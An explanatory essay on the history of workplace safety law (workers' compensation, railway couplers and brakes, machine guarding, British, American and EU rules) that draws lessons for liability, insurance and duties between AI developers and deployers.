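Deaths accounted for less than half of the expected cost of compensation. In New Jersey, the expected cost of all injuries was $8.81 per worker, or $8,810 for a plant of 1,000 workers, because about 120 of every thousand workers were kept off work by an injury beyond the waiting period each year. An employer could save more by preventing crushed fingers and broken legs than by preventing deaths.

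Studies of actual payments also found large increases. In Wisconsin, employers paid injured workers about 25 cents per $100 of wages in 1906 and 82 cents in 1913, after compensation began. The Stonega coal company's payments rose proportionally less, from 97 cents to $1.70, partly because Virginia's law was one of the least generous. In Ohio, only 2.9% of families who lost someone in a work accident received nothing in 1915.

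### Who paid for the benefits

Workers without a union paid for part of this increase through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor compared wages across states and years as the laws came in, allowing for changes in prices, skill and business conditions. Hourly earnings fell by about 2.2% in coal mining and 1.6% in the lumber industry. In the unionised building trades, the fall was only 0.3%, too small to distinguish from no change.

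Coal miners' pay fell by an estimated 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits. Insurance cost the employer about 1.67 cents for each cent of benefits, so on this estimate the miners paid for all of it. Pay fell more for non-union miners than for union members in most versions of the calculation, but one version showed no such difference.

A prominent employer in Washington state had predicted this result in 1911, when he said that competition would force firms to recover a proposed two-cent charge for first aid from wages.

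Employers still had a financial reason to prevent accidents after wages fell. The law lowered wages whatever a firm's accident record, so a firm that prevented a death still saved the cost of it. Workers may also have found the benefits worth the lower wages, because they could buy little accident insurance before the laws. Aetna would sell a coal miner as little as $250 of cover against accidental death, while a physician could buy $10,000. Families in states with higher benefits saved less, probably because they no longer had to prepare for an accident on their own.

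### Did fewer workers die?

Researchers have had to rely on deaths because reported injuries rose steeply once reporting brought payment. Fishback and Kantor review the work of three economists. James Chelius used death certificates, which recorded causes in a standard form. He compared each state's rate of deaths from machinery, excluding motor vehicles, with the national rate before and after the state's laws changed. David Buffum reanalysed the same data with additional controls, such as mining employment and state spending on safety inspection. Price Fishback studied coal mines, controlling for state mining rules, coal prices, strikes and the use of cutting machines.

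| Study | Deaths examined | Change linked to compensation laws |
|---|---|---|
| Chelius | Machinery, 26 states, 1900–1940 | Fell |
| Buffum | The same data | Fell by less, and in some versions not distinguishable from no change |
| Fishback | Coal mining, 23 states, 1903–1930 | Rose 28% |
| Buffum | Coal mining, a separate sample | Rose 19% |

Chelius divided deaths by the whole labour force, which included clerks and farmhands who never went near a machine. If factories in one state cut their hours, its death rate would fall even if each hour of work was just as dangerous. Better statistics could not fully correct these problems. The coal figures were more reliable because federal agencies counted the miners and recorded their working days, so the strongest evidence comes from coal mining, where deaths rose.

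Fishback's explanation is moral hazard. A coal loader worked in his own chamber, often far from any supervisor, and the company paid him by the ton. He could earn more by loading another car before setting new roof props. Under negligence law, he knew he would probably get nothing if the roof fell on him. Compensation reduced his financial loss from such an injury, so he had less reason to stop and set the props.

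The same shortcut in a mine could cause a bruise, a crushed leg or a death, and only one accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal. Miners who took more chances because compensation covered the common injuries would also have had more of the rare fatal ones, even though a man who died would not live to receive the benefit.

Compensation seems to have reduced deaths in factories but not in mines. Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to supervision and machine guards. A factory foreman could see sixty workers in two hours, while a mine foreman needed a day. Mine owners could have hired enough supervisors to check every chamber, but paying the claims was cheaper. Factory owners could also prevent many machinery accidents by fitting guards, which protected even a worker in a hurry.

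Better reporting is a rival explanation for the rise in coal deaths. Compensation gave a widow a reason to connect her husband's death to an injury weeks earlier, and the mine might otherwise have left that death out of its figures. But for reporting to explain the whole 28% rise, the earlier counts must have missed more than a fifth of deaths, which is a lot given how hard deaths were to hide. Reporting could easily explain part of the rise, though. An earlier version of Fishback's study found a clear increase only in states that sold the insurance themselves. Where private insurers sold all the insurance, the rise was smaller and could have been due to chance. Moral hazard alone doesn't explain that difference.

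Fishback and Kantor say the miners were certainly not worse off, because they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. That claim is too confident, because it assumes that miners judged the risk of a roof fall correctly and leaves out dead miners' families, most of whom received only a few years' earnings.

Congress made accidents more expensive for railways by restricting their legal defences, but claimants still had to prove fault. Aldrich estimates that the cost to a railway of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Buffum found that accidents fell. The higher cost may therefore have mattered more than the no-fault rule, at least where the employer controlled the danger.

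### Why small firms responded less

The plant owner in the example saves money only if he pays for deaths himself or his insurer lowers his premium when deaths fall. Setting a firm's premium by its own accident record is called experience rating. In the early years, insurers matched premiums to accident rates fairly well for whole industries and states but less accurately for individual firms. According to Aldrich, small companies paid essentially the same premium whatever their accident rate, and the new laws had little effect on them.

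Insurers could learn very little about a small firm's safety from its record. At 1.895 deaths per thousand workers a year, a workshop of 20 people would have one death about every 26 years, so ten years without a death might mean the owner was careful or lucky. If he paid for a guard, most of the saving went to the insurer, or to other firms in the same class through lower rates.

Insurers could instead inspect the workplace and base the premium on what they found, a method they called schedule rating. In coal mining, they compared each mine with a description of an ideal one and reduced the premium for mines that came close. This let a firm earn a discount before it had a long accident record. But firms earned the discount only for precautions on the insurer's list, and inspecting a small workshop might cost more than its premium.

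### Proposals for AI

Three types of proposal would apply these ideas to AI. Strict liability would make a developer or deployer pay without proof of carelessness, but the victim would usually still have to sue and prove what caused the harm. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money to pay claims. A no-fault fund would pay fixed amounts for listed harms, as workers' compensation does, perhaps in exchange for victims giving up the right to sue.

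In October 2020 the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compulsory insurance and a limit of €2 million for death or injury. The European Commission instead proposed the milder AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. The American law professor Gabriel Weil argued in 2024 for strict liability for harm from advanced AI, and for insurance requirements. Britain already has a narrower law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, under which the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victims of an accident the car causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

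The history of coal mines suggests that lawmakers should first ask who can prevent the harm most easily. A hospital patient can't check the software that sorts her referral letter, so the prospect of compensation won't make her careless. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car is in a similar position. The case for no-fault payment is strong for such people, but weaker for an accountant who files whatever an AI system drafts without reading it. Guaranteed compensation would give him even less reason to read it, and the developer can't watch every user, just as a mine owner couldn't watch every roof. In a similar case, the 2018 Act denies payment to a person whose negligence in letting the car drive itself was the sole cause of the accident.

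Developers and deployers can also prevent different failures. A developer can reduce the error rate of the referral software, but the hospital decides whether a nurse checks the letters the software marks as routine. If only the developer had to pay, the hospital might save money by removing the nurse. Under the 1897 Act, a man injured while working for a contractor could claim from the main firm, which could then recover the money from the contractor. For AI, the deployer could likewise pay first and recover from the developer when the model was at fault. The patient would then not have to work out which company had made the mistake. But a small deployer might not be able to recover the money if a large developer's contract rules it out.

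### Frequent losses and rare disasters

Insurers could price factory injuries because there were so many of them. A plant with 1,000 workers had about 130 compensable injuries a year, most similar to injuries elsewhere. Some AI harms may become as regular, including minor collisions by self-driving cars, mistaken payments by AI agents and welfare benefits wrongly stopped by automated decisions. A fund could pay a fixed sum for each of these harms and charge each company according to its record. Companies would need to report how often their systems performed each task, and an insurer would have to decide how much weight to give an old record after the developer replaces the model.

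Insurance against rare disasters is much harder to price. Like a workshop with 20 employees, even the largest AI developer could go years without a catastrophe whether its safeguards were excellent or poor, so its record would give an insurer almost no basis for a discount. The insurer would have to base the premium on the safeguards it found, much as in schedule rating. Specialist insurers already inspect AI systems before covering them, but nobody yet has a good estimate of how much any safeguard reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

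A disaster could also cost more than the company has. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in assets has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than its $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $2 million a year. A safeguard costing $10 million a year that halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but reduce the company's expected loss by only $1 million. Even under strict liability, owners who looked only at the money would not pay for the safeguard.

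Gillette's $50,000 limit would have had the same effect on a large factory. At New Jersey's rate, compensation for the 146 deaths in the Triangle fire would have been about $269,000, so the limit would have left more than four-fifths of it unpaid. Compulsory insurance raises the amount available, but only up to what insurers are willing to cover.

Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic. The damages would reflect the larger risk, and the developer would pay them before a catastrophe, while it still had the money. But judges or juries would have to estimate the chance of something that had never occurred, and two courts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

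The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires each American nuclear operator to carry private insurance, now about $500 million for a site, and every reactor operator to contribute to a shared fund after a larger accident. This brings the total to roughly $16 billion and gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The Act also caps the industry's total liability, so the public would bear the rest of a very large loss. A similar pool for AI would have few members, and their finances differ so much that Google could survive a claim that would bankrupt a start-up.

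Lawmakers should be careful about copying the other half of the 1911 bargain, in which workers gave up their right to sue. Workers gave up very little, since the average family had been getting half a year's earnings, so compensation raised what employers paid. American juries today sometimes award far more. In the Tesla case, the jury set compensation for one death and one serious injury at $129 million. If a fund paid modest fixed sums and barred lawsuits, developers might pay less for serious harm than they do now and have less reason to prevent it. A fund for small, common harms could avoid this by leaving people free to sue over deaths and serious injuries, as Britain did in 1897 for cases where the employer was negligent.

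## Safety duties on the makers of machines

Compensation gave employers a financial reason to want safer machinery, but they could buy only what manufacturers sold. Under the nineteenth-century fencing laws, mill owners added casings or hooks to equipment others had designed. On American railways, by contrast, inventors and suppliers developed a coupler and a brake that kept workers out of the most dangerous places on a freight train.

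### Automatic couplers and air brakes

Railways used to join freight cars with an iron link and two pins. A brakeman stood between the cars as they rolled together, guided the link into its socket and dropped in the pin. To separate the cars, he went back between them and pulled the pin out. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* describes how Eli Janney, a clerk in a Virginia dry goods store, found an alternative by hooking his fingers together. The coupler he patented in 1873 worked the same way, locking when the cars met. A later version let a trainman release it with a lever from the side of the car.

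George Westinghouse's automatic air brake let the driver stop the whole train from the engine, so brakemen no longer had to walk along the roofs turning a brake wheel on each car. Compressed air in a pipe running the length of the train kept the brakes off. When the driver let air out, the pressure in the pipe fell, and air from a reservoir on each car applied its brakes. If the train broke in two, air escaped from the pipe and the brakes came on automatically.

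By 1889, 95% of American passenger cars had air brakes but less than 8% of freight cars did, according to *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984). Passenger cars mostly stayed on their own railway, but freight cars travelled all over the country on other companies' trains. A railway that fitted brakes to its own freight cars gained little if it had to haul them among cars without brakes.

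Couplers had the same problem, and the number of designs made it worse. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 by 1887. That year the Master Car Builders' Association, a society of railway managers, adopted Janney's type as its standard. In 1888 his manufacturers gave up part of the patent so that competitors could make couplers that fitted his, but fewer than a tenth of freight cars had safety couplers that year.

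### What the Safety Appliance Act added

The U.S. Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, known as the Safety Appliance Act, required cars in interstate traffic after January 1898 to have couplers that joined on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. Each train also needed enough power-braked cars for the driver to control its speed without brakemen. The fine was $100 for each violation. An injured worker did not legally assume the risk of injury by continuing to work with illegal equipment.

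The Act dealt with compatibility without naming Janney or Westinghouse. It gave the railways' own association the job of setting a standard height for couplers, and required the Interstate Commerce Commission to set one if the association failed. A railway with enough braked cars could also refuse cars without brakes from other lines, which put pressure on companies that were slow to change.

Devices that were safe on their own could be dangerous when used together. In *Johnson v. Southern Pacific* (1904), reproduced on FindLaw, a brakeman had lost his hand while coupling a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types would not lock with each other. The Supreme Court held that the federal coupler law covered locomotives and that couplers had to work with the others they met in use. In 1908 it held that a railway could not escape liability by showing reasonable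 care of its equipment.

The Commission extended the deadline to August 1900 after railways complained that the depression of the mid-1890s had left them unable to pay for the equipment. These rates come from the yearly totals in McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*:

| Coupling accidents per thousand trainmen | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 1.73 | 48.7 |
| 1894 | 1.13 | 34.6 |
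| 1897 | 0.91 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 0.98 | 19.9 |
| 1901 | 0.78 | 11.4 |
| 1904 | 1.06 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 0.70 | 11.1 |

Aldrich lists the death rate of 1.73 under 1889, but McDonald's totals give exactly that rate for 1893, so the fall to 0.78 probably took eight years rather than twelve. More than half of the fall came in the first year, far too soon to be the effect of a law whose deadline was five years away. The depression, which left fewer freight cars to couple, is a likelier cause. The best evidence for the law is the 43% drop in the injury rate between 1900 and 1901, just as the extended deadline expired. The death rate changed less regularly, and by 1904 it was back above its 1900 level.

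### Did the railways need a law?

Because the equipment also raised productivity, as Aldrich points out, the railways might have adopted it without a law, and some had already made much progress. The Northern Pacific had air brakes on 75 to 80% of its freight cars by 1891, according to a note published by Stanford University. But Usselman cites the economist Albert Fishlow's finding that air brakes raised productivity much less than other improvements, such as steel rails. Usselman also found from the railways' correspondence that managers did not know at the time how much they would gain. The railways' lobbyists told Congress that the brakes and couplers would cost $25 million to $30 million and bankrupt the industry.

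The case for a law is stronger for couplers because a brakeman could stay out from between two cars only if both had the new type. By mid-1898, 68% of cars had it. If railways mixed their cars at random, both cars had it in about 46% of couplings (0.68 × 0.68). Webb's *The Economics Of Railroad Construction* reports that 99.3% of cars had it in 1910, which raises the share of couplings to nearly 99%. Equipping the last third of the cars therefore more than doubled the share of automatic couplings. The owners of those cars had the least interest in paying, since much of the benefit went to other companies' brakemen.

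The change probably began because of productivity, and the law helps explain why it reached nearly every car. *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*, a chapter of a 1978 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, similarly attributes universal adoption partly to federal law and notes that Congress often required technology that was already available.

The overall danger to trainmen fell much less. Between 1895 and 1901, their deaths from coupling, falls and overhead obstructions dropped from 3.64 to 2.81 per thousand, but deaths from all other causes rose from 2.81 to 4.54. Traffic was recovering from the depression over these years, so 1895 was probably unusually safe. But Webb also points out that railways needed air brakes to run very heavy freight trains safely. Companies may have used some of the extra braking power to run heavier and faster trains, which created other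 dangers.

In 1901, coupling killed 0.74 per thousand trainmen in Britain, slightly below the American rate, although Britain had not adopted automatic couplers. British workers could often lift the coupling chain with a hooked pole from beside the wagons. MPs nevertheless envied the American law. In 1899, according to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons proposed letting the Board of Trade require automatic couplings in Britain too.

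### Electric motors in the factory

Electric motors eventually replaced the overhead factory shafts that Parliament had argued about in 1856. At first, owners often used one large motor in place of the steam engine and kept the shafts and belts. Later they gave each machine its own motor, powered through a wire. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) places the change between 1880 and 1930, and considers the energy it saved less important than the increase in output from the same labour and capital.

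Removing the line shafts meant that workers could no longer get caught in them, and nobody had to climb a ladder to oil them or put back a slipped belt. It also removed the danger of broken belts, which Assembly's *Line Shafts and Belts* says often injured machine operators. Workers could also stop one machine completely without stopping the rest. Manufacturers could then fit an interlock, a switch that cuts the power when somebody opens the guard. Factories still needed guards for the blades, rollers and dies, which remained dangerous.

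Electrification makes it hard to measure what the safety laws achieved. American states passed their compensation laws while factories were replacing their shafts with electric motors. Comparing injuries before and after a state's law would therefore credit the law with preventing accidents that the motors had prevented. Aldrich lists electrification and lower staff turnover among the largely independent reasons for the fall in manufacturing injuries between 1926 and 1939. To separate the effects, a researcher would need to compare factories with similar machinery under different laws, and the national injury series does not allow this.

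The same caution applies to the fencing Acts. They may have encouraged some owners to buy motors by making shafts more expensive to keep, but motors also raised output, which gave owners a reason to switch even where inspectors never visited.

### British and European duties on makers

A small factory owner buying one lathe could not tell its maker what to supply, as a large railway could tell car builders. Section 17 of Britain's Factories Act 1937 therefore made it an offence to sell or hire out a new power-driven machine for factory use unless screws and bolts on revolving shafts were sunk or covered and most toothed gearing was encased. The section did not apply to the blade or die where the machine did its work. In *Biddle v Truvox Engineering* (1952), a judge held that an injured worker could not sue the seller for breaching the section. The worker could still sue his employer over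 an unfenced machine, so the employer paid for a danger that the manufacturer had built in.

Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 covered the whole machine and applied to anyone who designed, made, imported or supplied it for use at work. They had to make it safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", test it, and give buyers the information needed to use it safely. At first these duties protected only people who used the machine properly, and not anyone who disregarded the maker's instructions. Parliament amended the section in 1987 to expressly cover setting, cleaning and maintenance, tasks during which many Victorian millworkers had been hurt.

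Under the 1974 Act, a maker could pass part of the duty to the buyer only if the buyer promised in writing to take specified steps to make the machine safe. The promise relieved the maker only as far as was reasonable. A maker could therefore supply an unguarded press to a firm that had agreed in writing to build it into a fenced production line, but could not escape the duty just by printing a disclaimer in the manual.

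The European Community's Machinery Directive of 1989 went further by setting out how makers should choose between precautions. Its requirements applied from 1993, and a machine that met them could be sold throughout the Community. The maker had to identify the hazards, keep a technical file and put a CE mark on the machine to declare that it complied. For most machines, no outside body checked that declaration first. A separate directive of the same year required employers to choose suitable equipment and maintain it.

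### Remove the hazard, guard it, then warn

The 1989 directive required makers to first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as possible, then protect people against the remaining risks, and only then warn users about any that were left. A maker could not choose a warning just because it was the cheapest option.

| Step | How it works | Mill or railway example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
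| Remove the hazard | Design the machine so that the danger is absent | A motor on each loom in place of an overhead shaft | The design staying unchanged |
| Guard it | Put something between the person and the danger | A strap-hook or a casing | The guard staying in place and working |
| Warn | Tell people about the danger that remains | The advice of 1854 to wear close-fitting clothes near shafts | Everyone remembering, every time |

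A warning is the weakest precaution because it has to work for every worker on every shift. But removing one hazard can introduce another. Air brakes meant that men no longer had to work on the roofs of rail cars, but somebody still had to go between the cars to connect the air hoses. The maker therefore has to assess the new design as a whole, not just check that the old hazard is gone.

### Why people remove guards

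Workers have long disabled the safety devices that manufacturers fit to machines. McDonald describes how the first American railway worker to die in service was killed in 1831, when the boiler of the locomotive *Best Friend of Charleston* exploded. According to reports at the time, the fireman had held down the safety valve because the noise annoyed him.

Workers usually remove or disable guards because the guards interfere with production. A guard may hide the work from the operator or force him to stop the machine to clear each jam. If he is paid by the piece, he loses money at each stop, and a supervisor with an order to finish may ignore a missing guard. Some tasks are impossible with the guard closed. A fitter setting up a new tool may need to watch it move, and if the maker has provided no safe slow speed for this, he will disable the interlock.

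The best-known survey of the problem, published by the federation of German accident insurers in 2006, found that firms had defeated about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or temporarily. It linked about a quarter of machine accidents to this tampering. The figures are estimates from a questionnaire, but even half that rate would mean that guards were often defeated in factories that had bought safe machines.

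The German researchers developed a way to predict which guards people would defeat. The designer lists every task, including cleaning and clearing jams, and checks whether someone can do each one with the safeguard working. The designer then considers what a person would gain by defeating the safeguard, such as speed, a better view or less effort. A version of this method appeared in the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the international standard on interlocks. If the incentive is strong, the designer should first change the machine so that people can work with the guard in place, and only then make the guard harder to defeat.

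This makes some tampering the maker's responsibility, because a guard that makes ordinary work impossible is badly designed. The employer is still responsible for choosing a suitable machine, checking the guards and not rewarding people for working without them.

### The EU Machinery Regulation and learning machines

The 1989 directive and its successors were written for machines that would behave on the factory floor much as they had when the maker assessed them. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces the current directive on 20 January 2027, also covers machines whose behaviour changes through learning. It has special rules for safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour", such as a system that learns to recognise people and stops a robot's arm when somebody comes near.

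An outside body must assess such a system before sale, so the maker can't just declare that it complies. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes the main design requirements. The machine must stay within its defined task and permitted range of movement. People must be able to correct it, and it must be able to record data about its safety decisions. That data must be kept for a year. The Regulation does not explain how behaviour must evolve to count, so it is arguable whether these rules cover a vision system that the maker trains once and then freezes.

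Mahler also points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where it goes. In his hospital example, the maker might confine a delivery robot to the pharmacy and laboratory wings, or equip it to detect people so that it can use public corridors. If the hospital buys the confined version and later sends it down a corridor full of patients, the maker's assessment no longer covers what the robot is doing, even though its software has not changed.

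The Regulation covers some of these changes as "substantial modifications", which are physical or digital changes that the maker did not plan, that create or increase a danger, and that require significant new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's duties for the machine, or for the part affected. Ordinary adjustments within the maker's limits do not count.

Until 2026, the AI Act was also due to apply to many of these safety systems. The Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped on human oversight and record-keeping but set different periods for keeping the data. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, made the Machinery Regulation the main law for AI in machines. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly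 to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* notes that this matches the date for the AI Act's own high-risk rules, so the move should cause no further delay. Until then, makers can use standards written under the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the end of double assessment and put the saving for a typical smaller firm at up to €600,000 in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association for technology companies and has an interest in a high estimate, but assessing the same emergency stop twice would have added little safety. Whether protection stays as strong will depend on what the Commission writes.

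### Dividing duties between AI developer and deployer

Control is divided in the same way for AI systems, although most are not part of a machine. For example, a developer might sell an AI agent that reads and pays invoices. The developer trains the model and decides which controls customers get. The deployer writes the agent's standing instructions, called the prompt, connects it to a bank account and decides when an employee has to approve a payment. The deployer can remove safeguards, as a mill owner could remove a guard, and can also give the agent new powers in a few minutes.

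The safest arrangement is to give each duty to whoever controls the feature in question:

| Feature | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Test it, correct faults and disclose known failures | Test it on the firm's own work and report faults |
| Prompt | Prevent prompts from switching off essential safeguards | Record each version and test it before use |
| Permissions | Start with few, and let customers grant them separately | Grant only what the task needs |
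| Human approval | Make it quick to use, and record when someone turns it off | Give staff the time and authority to refuse |
| Updates | Announce changes that could affect safety | Test again before relying on the new version |

The order of preference from machine safety applies to the agent too. The developer could remove a hazard by letting customers restrict payments to suppliers they have approved, so that the agent can't pay a stranger because of a forged invoice. Requiring an employee to approve payments is a guard. A notice telling staff to check the agent's work is only a warning, and a developer shouldn't rely on a warning where it could offer a restriction.

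Human approval is also the safeguard that a busy firm is most likely to remove. If the agent makes 400 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes three hours and twenty minutes. A manager will be tempted to turn approval off, or the employee will start clicking "approve" without reading. If only 20 of the payments go to new suppliers or are unusually large, checking just those takes ten minutes. A developer whose only options are approval for every payment or for none should expect many customers to choose none, and should share responsibility for the result.

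The deployer has to test the model together with the software it will work with, because the developer can't foresee every combination. The model and the bank's software might each work as described, while the agent misreads the bank's "payment pending" message as a failure and pays twice. The two couplers in the *Johnson* case posed the same kind of problem. A small firm can't examine the model, however, so it needs the developer to tell it about known failures and provide a way to test without moving real money.

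A rule like the one on substantial modification could settle who is responsible after a deployer changes an agent. The developer would publish the range of prompts, permissions and approval settings it had tested. A deployer working within that range would have only a user's duties. A deployer that let the agent open bank accounts, when the developer had tested it only for paying invoices, would take on the developer's duties for that use. The developer would have to keep the range wide enough for ordinary work, since otherwise it could shift responsibility for almost every accident onto its customers.

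The AI Act already transfers the developer's duties to a firm that turns an existing system into a high-risk one. The 2026 amendments specify what the original developer must give that firm, including technical documents, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the developer doesn't have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Britain's 1974 Act relieved a manufacturer of its duty only when the buyer had agreed to take particular precautions. Under the AI Act, the developer's own statement is enough, so a firm that ignores it could take on all the duties without the information it needs to carry them out.

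## How long protection took, and why

Britain's 1937 rule on the sale of unguarded machines came 104 years after a Royal Commission proposed a fencing law. Protection could stall at any of four stages. An official body had to recommend a remedy for a known danger, the legislature had to pass it, inspectors had to enforce it, and the law had to spread beyond the first industry or state.

| | Known hazard to official recommendation | Recommendation to statute | Statute to enforcement | Enforcement to coverage of most factory workers |
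|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fencing | 1828–1833: 5 years | 1833–1844: 11 years | 1844–1854: 10 years (high shafts) | 1854–1878: 24 years |
| British boilers | 1803–1817: 14 years (steamships) | 1817–1882: 65 years (inquiries on land) | 1882: no delay | 1882–1901: 19 years |
| American factories | 1830s–1870: about 35 years | 1870–1877: 7 years | 1877–1879: 2 years | 1879–1970: 91 years |

The starting dates are the least certain, because workers knew about a danger long before anyone wrote it down. One of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803. In 1828 a radical newspaper printed Robert Blincoe's account of his childhood in the mills, which described a girl being caught by a turning shaft. In America, according to the US Department of Labor, labour groups were investigating workshops and publishing their findings as early as the 1830s.

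Some of the later dates make the law look better than it was. Inspectors enforced the duty to fence high shafts for only two years before Parliament cut it back, and Parliament did not restore much of the strict duty until 1891. The 1817 boiler proposal came from a Commons committee on passenger steamships. If we count instead from 1866, when Rawlinson recommended inspection on land, the wait for a statute was 16 years, and the 1882 Act provided only for inquiries after an explosion. The American dates before 1970 are for Massachusetts alone. Fishback counts eight states that still had no factory inspection law in 1930.

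The longest wait for a statute was for boilers, and the longest wait for coverage was among American factory workers. The British fencing law moved slowly at every stage after the first recommendation. No single cause is likely to explain all three delays.

### Missing information

Ignorance explains little of the delay in passing a law requiring machinery to be fenced. The commissioners of 1833 reported that mill accidents were preventable, since the more careful mills were already preventing them. But Parliament left machinery out of the Act it passed that summer, as Cobbett reminded MPs in an 1856 debate (Hansard). A committee returned to the subject in 1841, but the government's 1843 factory bill failed because of a quarrel over church control of factory schools.

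After 1844, the inspectors held back from full enforcement partly because they mistakenly believed that high shafts were harmless. Cobbett added that full enforcement seemed unnecessary because many owners had fitted safety devices soon after the Act passed. Martineau's own estimate of eleven or twelve deaths a year on the shafts implies roughly 115 deaths in the ten years before full enforcement, although fencing would not have prevented them all.

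Much of the government's ignorance about boilers was its own fault, because it repeatedly declined to pay for expert investigations. Massachusetts, by contrast, set up a bureau to collect the facts in 1869 and passed a law eight years later.

### Organised employers

The National Association of Factory Occupiers formed in April 1855. Within about fifteen months, the millowners had petitioned for Horner's removal, commissioned Martineau's pamphlet and won a change in the law. The association formed too late to explain why Parliament took until 1844 to require fencing or why the inspectors left high shafts alone until 1854.

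Colonel Patten said openly that he had introduced their bill at the suggestion of factory owners in his constituency. He presented petitions for it from almost every part of the United Kingdom. Cobbett pointed out that in 1833 Patten had also moved for the Royal Commission that first recommended fencing.

Not every owner agreed with the Association. Its members asked one of the Addisons, a family of Bradford millowners, to come to London and support the bill. Then a strap caught a boy of about sixteen in the Addisons' mill, at the one drum where they had forgotten to fit a hook. Addison was convinced that every drum in the country needed one.

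Some MPs expected the Association to attack the factory laws as a whole next. Colonel Dunne tried to adjourn the debate for that reason and lost by 198 votes to 9. His fear proved wrong, since Parliament extended the laws to many more industries in the 1860s. The owners won in 1856 partly because they asked for a limited change and had a real legal grievance.

American employers also delayed legislation, but often not for long. In Connecticut the Knights of Labor, then the main labour organisation, began asking for a law in 1885. Opponents said that inspection would be expensive, expose trade secrets and discourage employers' voluntary efforts. The state passed a law in 1887. In Pennsylvania a bill failed that year. In 1889 a senator held up a second bill in committee until the reformer Florence Kelley and her allies persuaded a sugar company to press him. The bill passed, but the legislature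 provided no money for inspectors' salaries.

Missouri passed a broad inspection law in 1891 but did not create a department to enforce it until 1901. In 1899 the head of the state's labour bureau called the law a "dead letter". British inspectors also took ten years to enforce the fencing of high shafts.

### Competition between states

A state that regulated its factories risked losing them to a neighbour that did not. In 1910, the historian E. H. Downey listed the fear of discouraging investment among the reasons Iowa was one of the last northern states to pass an inspection law. He also blamed powerful business interests, a lack of information about other states' laws and rural legislators who knew little about industry.

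But states also copied each other. W. F. Willoughby, a federal investigator, observed in 1897 that as more states adopted a measure, the pressure on the rest increased. Several states copied parts of the Massachusetts Act word for word. Competition between states can't explain the delay in Britain, where one Parliament made the law for the whole country, although owners there did have foreign rivals.

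Competition for industry may explain more of the delay in the South. Fishback finds that in any given year a southern state without an inspection law was less than half as likely to adopt one as a similar state elsewhere. Southern states were trying to attract textile mills, but they also had different politics, and he can't separate the two effects with his figures.

The federal system also delayed national coverage. Until the late 1930s the Supreme Court generally held that manufacturing was outside Congress's power to regulate trade between states, so Congress could protect railway workers but not most factory workers. That obstacle was gone by about 1940, but Congress did not pass the Occupational Safety and Health Act until some thirty years later.

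### Adults who could look after themselves

Legislators readily protected children, and then women, but many believed that a grown man could judge his own risks. This belief had more effect on whom the first laws covered than on when they passed. Britain's 1856 Act had distinguished men from women and children. In America, New Jersey's law of 1883 and New York's of 1886 applied mainly to women and children, and Pennsylvania's covered only workplaces that employed at least ten women and children.

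Men in those workplaces benefited too, since a guard on a shaft protected everyone near it. Coal miners did not benefit in this way, because American coal mines employed no women. Ohio's 1884 law covered any factory with ten or more workers of either sex, so the belief was not an absolute barrier.

### The failure of the common law

Opponents of regulation, including Martineau and the boiler committee of 1871, relied on the threat of lawsuits to make employers careful. Most victims recovered little or no compensation, so this reliance on the courts delayed protection further.

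When the courts became more generous to injured workers, employers began to ask for legislation. In 1902 the supreme court of Washington State ruled that a worker who had reported a danger and been told to carry on had not accepted the risk. Employers feared losing the accepted-risk defence altogether and helped pass a Factory Inspection Act the next year. The Act made an unguarded machine evidence of negligence, but it also let employers have their workplaces certified as safe. Some lower courts then rejected claims from workers in certified workplaces. In 1905 employers got the legislature to require "reasonable" safeguards instead of "proper" ones.

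### Did large employers slow the laws down?

Fishback tested the influence of large employers with a panel of American states from 1869 to 1930. For each state without a law, he estimated how the chance of adopting one in a given year varied with the average size of its factories, the number of its workers and the strength of its unions. He compared the results with the predictions of three theories:

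| | Adoption | Range of rules | Money for inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformers imposed rules on large firms | Earlier | Wider | Unclear |
| Large firms used rules to raise rivals' costs | Earlier | Wider | More |
| Large firms resisted rules | Later | Narrower | Less |
| Result for factories | Earlier | Not tested | Not tested |
| Result for coal mines | No clear effect | Narrower (weak evidence) | Less |

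Each additional worker per factory raised a state's chance of adopting inspection in a given year by about 5%. A difference of about five workers, which was common between states, raised it by roughly a quarter. This counts against the idea that large manufacturers blocked inspection, but it fits the other two theories. Reformers may have pushed harder where factories were bigger and more mechanised, or large firms that already had guards may have wanted smaller competitors to pay for them too.

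States with stronger unions did not adopt inspection earlier, as they probably would have if reformers and workers were forcing it on large firms. Fishback thinks this favours the theory about rivals' costs, but the union result was too uncertain to settle the matter.

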